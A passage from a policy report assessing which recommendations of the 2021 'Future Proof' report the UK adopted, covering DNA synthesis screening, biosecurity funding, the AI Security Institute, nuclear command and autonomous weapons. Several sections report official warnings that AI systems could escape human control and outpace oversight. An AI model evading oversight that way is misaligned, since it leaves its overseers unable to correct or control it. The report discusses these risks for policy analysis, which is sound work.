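Under a voluntary scheme, companies that screen carefully bear the cost and may lose business to those that don't, and the customers who most need checking have a reason to avoid careful companies. In *Competitive Compliance* (2026), Franz, Hovde and Weathers argue that a common legal standard would put companies on an equal footing, and that free screening tools have made compliance much cheaper. They cite an analysis of the UK that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such ratio depends on a guess about how often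 screening would prevent a disaster, so it could be far too high or far too low. But the costs are modest enough that preventing even one catastrophe could justify them.

Progress towards a law has been slow. In July 2025 the government said that it would put the guidance on a statutory footing "if deemed necessary and appropriate". A year later officials had surveyed companies and users about uptake, but the decision was still planned for the next 12 months. The government also promised to "scope options to legislate" on the strategy's recommendations when parliamentary time allowed. In August 2026 a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, based on unnamed sources, reported that ministers were considering amending existing law to make laboratories verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying requests to the authorities.

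British law alone could have only a limited effect, because the trade is international. The American rules also have a large gap. The latest US policy applies to federally funded science and leaves the rest to Congress, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The British guidance is broader, addressing all providers and users, but it is voluntary, and neither implementation report records any new regulation of the machines. The fourth recommendation is therefore **partly adopted**.

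### Research money and delivery

Future Proof's third research recommendation was to invest more in applied biosecurity research. Ord and colleagues added a caution about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. In a July 2026 report, the government has since warned that new technology is speeding up such experiments and raising the risk of accidents. The national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, has also updated what it expects of scientists whose work others could misuse.

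For some years, funding specifically for biosecurity research was modest. It included a £15 million fund to turn new technology into working systems, £1.5 million for research on tracing the origin of microbes, and a £2 million innovation competition. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £65 million is for surveillance and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and treatments. The other £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will initially work on detecting threats earlier and developing countermeasures faster.

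Ministers say the lab has up to £300 million behind it. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), up to £200 million of this comes from OpenAI and Anthropic as computing and model credits, access to models and technical support. That contribution won't pay for laboratory staff or equipment, but the public money alone is a large increase, so the recommendation is **adopted**. The lab was announced too recently to judge its research.

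Opinion on the wider strategy has been fairly favourable. Mauroni (2026), in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, praised it as "well-developed and well-executed", despite having had some issues with the 2023 version. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* said the real test was whether investment and coordinated work would match the ambition.

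The government's own *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) put delivery of the short-term commitments at 100%. Some of those commitments were easy to meet because they only required the government to "scope" a system or draw up a plan. Several of the harder ones have since produced results. For example, fourteen departments and agencies now use the Biothreats Radar, which brings together information on outbreaks, and officials relied on it during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak.

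The government has had more difficulty with buildings. In July 2025 it aimed to procure the main suppliers for UKHSA's new centre within 12 months. In July 2026 the business case was still awaiting final approval, and the government now aimed to find a main construction contractor over the following year.

### The think tank's part in the strategy

Ministers had promised a new biological security strategy before *Future Proof* came out, and other organisations besides the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had proposals for it. The government's call for evidence drew 118 responses, 46% of them from academia and 19% from industry, according to *UK biological security strategy*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

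Two details point more directly to *Future Proof*. The first is the name of the Biological Security Leadership Council, although officials could have independently based it on the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which Ord and colleagues had suggested as a model. The second, which is harder to explain as coincidence, is a sentence in the minister Pat McFadden's foreword to the 2025 implementation report. It is almost identical to the statement in *Future Proof* that metagenomics could identify "new, unexpected pathogens in the first few infected patients, rather than months later". Whoever drafted the foreword had probably read *Future Proof* or something that borrowed from it. That doesn't show that *Future Proof* led to the hospital programme, which may have grown out of work at Guy's and St Thomas'.

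The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's involvement in DNA screening is much better documented. It ran a workshop for DSIT on the obstacles to screening in October 2023, a year before the guidance appeared. It also sits on the panel that recommended the guidance, and in January 2026 DSIT invited it to present its cost-benefit analysis of screening. This is good evidence that officials heard from the think tank while making the policy, but weaker evidence that the 2021 report influenced them, because by then the think tank was making its case to them directly.

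## Artificial intelligence, from the report to the AI Security Institute

Britain now spends far more on AI safety than "Future Proof" recommended in 2021, and much of the money goes through an institute the report did not propose. The government has done much less on weapons, where most of the report's recommendations would have cost little.

Ord and colleagues sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, for example by making fake videos to disrupt politics. Accidents happen when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and they become more serious as AI moves into vehicles and power systems. Structural risks build up more slowly, as widespread use of AI entrenches existing discrimination, puts many people out of work or concentrates power in a few companies and states. According to *Future Proof*, even the AI of 2021 could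 contribute to an extreme risk if enough people used it.

"Future Proof" also warned about AI as capable as a person. In a survey of hundreds of scientists, the median estimate for its arrival was 2040, and the report said there was no reason to expect progress to stop there. Such a system could be very useful, but the report described it as an extreme risk if its goals did not match human ones.

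### From a strategy to an institute

In September 2021 ministers published the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan mostly about investment, skills and growth. In one passage they wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people) that did not share human aims. They did not set up a body to deal with this risk.

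In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. It had become the Frontier AI Taskforce by September, and ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. They argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments could not make good rules for a technology they understood so poorly. The institute would build up the evidence, and its remit covered both safety and security.

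In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are forms of misuse. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the turn towards defence, citing AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the security weaknesses of the most advanced AI. AISI also kept working on the risk that AI systems might escape human control, which became its most prominent subject in 2026.

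By September 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, also had an AI Taskforce, which leads wider work on AI across government. In November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

Ord and colleagues wanted an independent institute that would audit departments' plans and answer to Parliament. AISI is instead part of the government and examines companies' models. When its directors wrote to Burnham in November about the danger of losing control of AI, the letter became public because he asked them to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

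### Tracking, expertise and research money

The first AI recommendation in *Future Proof* was that the government should build its own capacity to measure progress in AI and work out what it meant for society, at £600,000 a year. *Future Proof* suggested either a small new body or a bigger budget for an advisory centre's existing monitoring. The AI Security Institute (AISI) instead tests the leading models itself and publishes results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

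One of AISI's measures is the length of the cyber-security tasks that AI can complete alone. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI had found this length doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. Tasks become about 2.8 times longer in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and about 5.3 times longer if it doubles every five. A government that knows which is happening can plan its defences much better, which is why *Future Proof* recommended the tracking. The recommendation is **adopted**.

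The second proposal in "Future Proof" was a British version of TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists with legislators. It would have put AI experts in Parliament and the civil service, at a cost of £1.5 million a year. "Future Proof" also proposed permanent technical posts in the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and other bodies, a fund to help agencies pay for specialists, and training for existing officials.

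AISI alone now has over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* by the AI minister, Narayan (2026). The £1.5 million would have paid for about 15 people at £100,000 each. But AISI's experts work in one institute, mostly on companies' models, while the proposal was meant to spread knowledge more widely. An MP scrutinising a bill or a Home Office official buying software needs an expert close at hand. The recommendation is **partly adopted**.

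*Future Proof* proposed £35 million a year of free computing power for people working on AI safety and on uses such as medical research and cutting carbon emissions. It argued that a shortage of computing power in universities had pushed research towards short-term aims. The government has since built the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which researchers can apply to use for free. Ministers put the investment at £300 million in 2023, more than eight years of spending at the proposed rate. Safety researchers have to compete for time with scientists from many other fields, but *Future Proof* also intended to support some of those fields, so this recommendation is **adopted**.

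They also asked for more money for technical safety research, without naming a sum. They listed four subjects:

- alignment, or getting AI systems to learn the goals people intend
- robustness, or making systems behave well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions
- interpretability, or understanding how a model works inside
- assurance, or finding strong evidence that a system is safe enough for high-stakes use

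"Future Proof" suggested several funders, including the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government was then setting up. ARIA later committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which looks for mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave and so falls mainly under assurance. In 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund with an initial £15 million or so from the government and outside partners. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards. That is more than twice the yearly cost of the entire 2021 package, although AISI will presumably spend it over several years. This recommendation is also **adopted**.

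### Testing the government's own systems

*Future Proof* proposed stress-testing the computer and AI systems that government itself uses, especially in defence, so it is a mistake, though an easy one, to credit AISI with carrying this out. Testing would take place during development and training, in early use, at regular intervals and again before retirement. Friendly hackers would attack the software and hardware and try to trick the staff, and the armed forces would include such attacks in their exercises. The report put the cost at £200,000 a year, which looks very low for so much work.

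AISI's tests of companies' models help indirectly, since departments may use the same models. But a model that does well in those tests can still be dangerous if a department gives it access to the wrong files, and only a test of the department's own system would reveal this.

Two recent pilots come closer. Officials used advanced AI to look for weaknesses in government systems and, according to the Cabinet Office, found and fixed more than a thousand. The government plans to extend the work. But the pilots examined computer systems in general, so they don't show how well departments test the AI they are beginning to rely on.

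In late November 2026 a cyber attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said AI had probably assisted the attack, and he ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised to review whether the rules it is writing for hospitals and utilities in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should also cover its own services. Two pilots and a review after an attack fall well short of testing throughout a system's life, so the recommendation is **partly adopted**.

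### Nuclear command and autonomous weapons

"Future Proof" recommended that the Ministry of Defence work out how Britain could credibly promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications altogether. Britain would then make the promise and press other countries to do the same. It argued that, given the history of nuclear near misses, automation would make an accidental launch more likely and bring too little benefit to justify the risk.

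In 2022 the UK, the United States and France jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. A joint promise by three nuclear powers also helps establish an international norm. But it is narrower than what *Future Proof* recommended. It still allows AI to sort radar data or rank options, and a false alarm from that software could mislead the person making the decision. *Future Proof* also recommended that Britain renounce cyber operations against other countries' nuclear command systems, which the promise does not cover. The recommendation is **partly adopted**.

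On autonomous weapons, "Future Proof" asked only for a better definition. The Ministry of Defence's definition required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. Nothing then in development could do that, so the report called the definition almost meaningless. The definition also made it harder to negotiate with governments that set a lower bar. Under it, a country could truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while building weapons that select their own targets.

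In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons also called for a workable definition. The government replied in 2024 that it did not intend to adopt one, so the recommendation counts as **not adopted**. The old definition has since become less far-fetched, because AI agents can now take a general instruction and work out the steps themselves.

"Future Proof" proposed a Defence Software Safety Authority, at £5 million a year, to regulate military systems that contain AI. It would have been a new branch of the Defence Safety Authority, which already had branches for explosives and nuclear safety. The report suggested that the new body issue its rules as a Joint Service Publication, one of the Ministry of Defence's standard policy documents. In November 2024 the ministry issued a Joint Service Publication on dependable AI, which requires defence organisations to make a senior person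 responsible for using the technology safely and ethically. The ministry did this through its existing structure, without the proposed regulator. The recommendation is **partly adopted**.

### The measures of late 2026

On 12 October 2026 the government announced work on AI incidents, mostly promising to explore options. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are studying how to respond if autonomous agents cause a serious incident. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. Ministers are also considering how companies and operators should report incidents and near misses, and whether to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services against loss of control.

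The Treasury's package of 24 October had firmer commitments. Besides the money for AISI and biosecurity, it included £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for defence, and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It also set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, one of the structural risks in the 2021 report. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at over £600 million, including money for chip design and British AI companies.

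On 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government's own scientists were now warning the Prime Minister about a danger that outside researchers had been trying to interest the government in five years earlier.

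Burnham described the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

### Whether AISI needs legal powers

Burnham proposed four principles for the compact. Twelve days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed ten gaps in Britain's own arrangements, and several of them match his principles closely:

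| Burnham's principle | Related gaps in Britain, according to the MPs |
|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | No power to stop a dangerous system; weak controls on training and on use inside companies |
| Developers share what they know and report incidents quickly | No mandatory incident reporting; too little safety evidence before release; poor protection for whistleblowers |
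| Independent experts can check developers' work | No legal right of access to models; no independent verification of safety claims |
| AI stays out of the hands of bad actors | Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed |

Ministers had long preferred to leave AISI without such powers. In October 2025 a peer asked whether it would gain binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That works reasonably well for a medical tool or a lending program, but less well for a dangerous general-purpose model still inside the company that made it, because there may be no British regulator in a position to examine it.

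A better argument for the present arrangement is that companies may be more open with scientists who cannot punish them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but describes its path as delicate now that calls for regulation are growing. But companies that cooperate voluntarily can choose what to show. Byrne, the MP who chairs the business committee that had listed the ten gaps, complained at Burnham's hearing on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

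Parliament could solve this without making AISI a regulator, by giving a separate body the power to demand access and halt a release, and letting AISI supply the technical judgement. The letter of 29 November makes a power of this kind look more urgent, because finding a danger is of limited use if nobody can make a company act on it.

Legislation has been slow. After Labour took office in 2024, ministers planned an AI Bill that would have covered large language models and made the institute an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. By late 2026 attention had moved to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed. In October the government tabled a clause to add to the bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as giving the government very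 broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The Prime Minister's summary of the bill on 30 November mentioned essential services, data centres and the reporting of attacks within 24 hours, but not inspections of AI companies. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

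### The report's part in this

One commenter on an online forum credited *Future Proof* with the National AI Strategy's passage on long-term risk, but this is weak evidence without confirmation from someone who worked on the text. The strategy did appear three months after the report, and both included concerns about very capable AI with the wrong goals. However, ministers had already promised an AI strategy, and researchers had been discussing the idea for years.

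The case that the report influenced AISI rests mainly on Jade Leung, the report's contributor from OpenAI, who also sat on the board of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. She later became AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in establishing AISI. She stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

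Someone who helped write a recommendation that government should track AI progress later helped build the body that does it. This is good evidence that she had influence, but much weaker evidence that the report did, because she would probably have brought the same ideas to the job if nobody had published it.

The timing also makes it less likely that the report was the main cause. "Future Proof" called for action within twelve months, but that deadline passed in June 2022 without a taskforce or an institute. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ministers announced the first taskforce five months later. Burnham told MPs that Sunak deserved the credit for establishing AISI. Sunak had several other advisers, including Henry de Zoete, now one of AISI's directors, and the investor Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce. Matthew Clifford, who helped to organise the Bletchley summit, had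 interviewed two of the report's lead authors on his podcast in 2021, so at least one person close to the decisions knew the report, though that does not show it changed his mind.

Cremer and Kemp had objected to a small circle of well-funded experts advising the powerful without a check from the public. Their objection applies more strongly to AISI than to *Future Proof*, because members of that circle now hold public office. Leung's move from OpenAI also raises the question of AISI's independence from the companies it tests. Ministers could reply that in 2023 few people outside those companies and a handful of research groups knew enough to do the work. An AI company would also be unlikely to want the Prime Minister to read AISI's letter, and the MPs who have since asked for stricter rules answer to voters.
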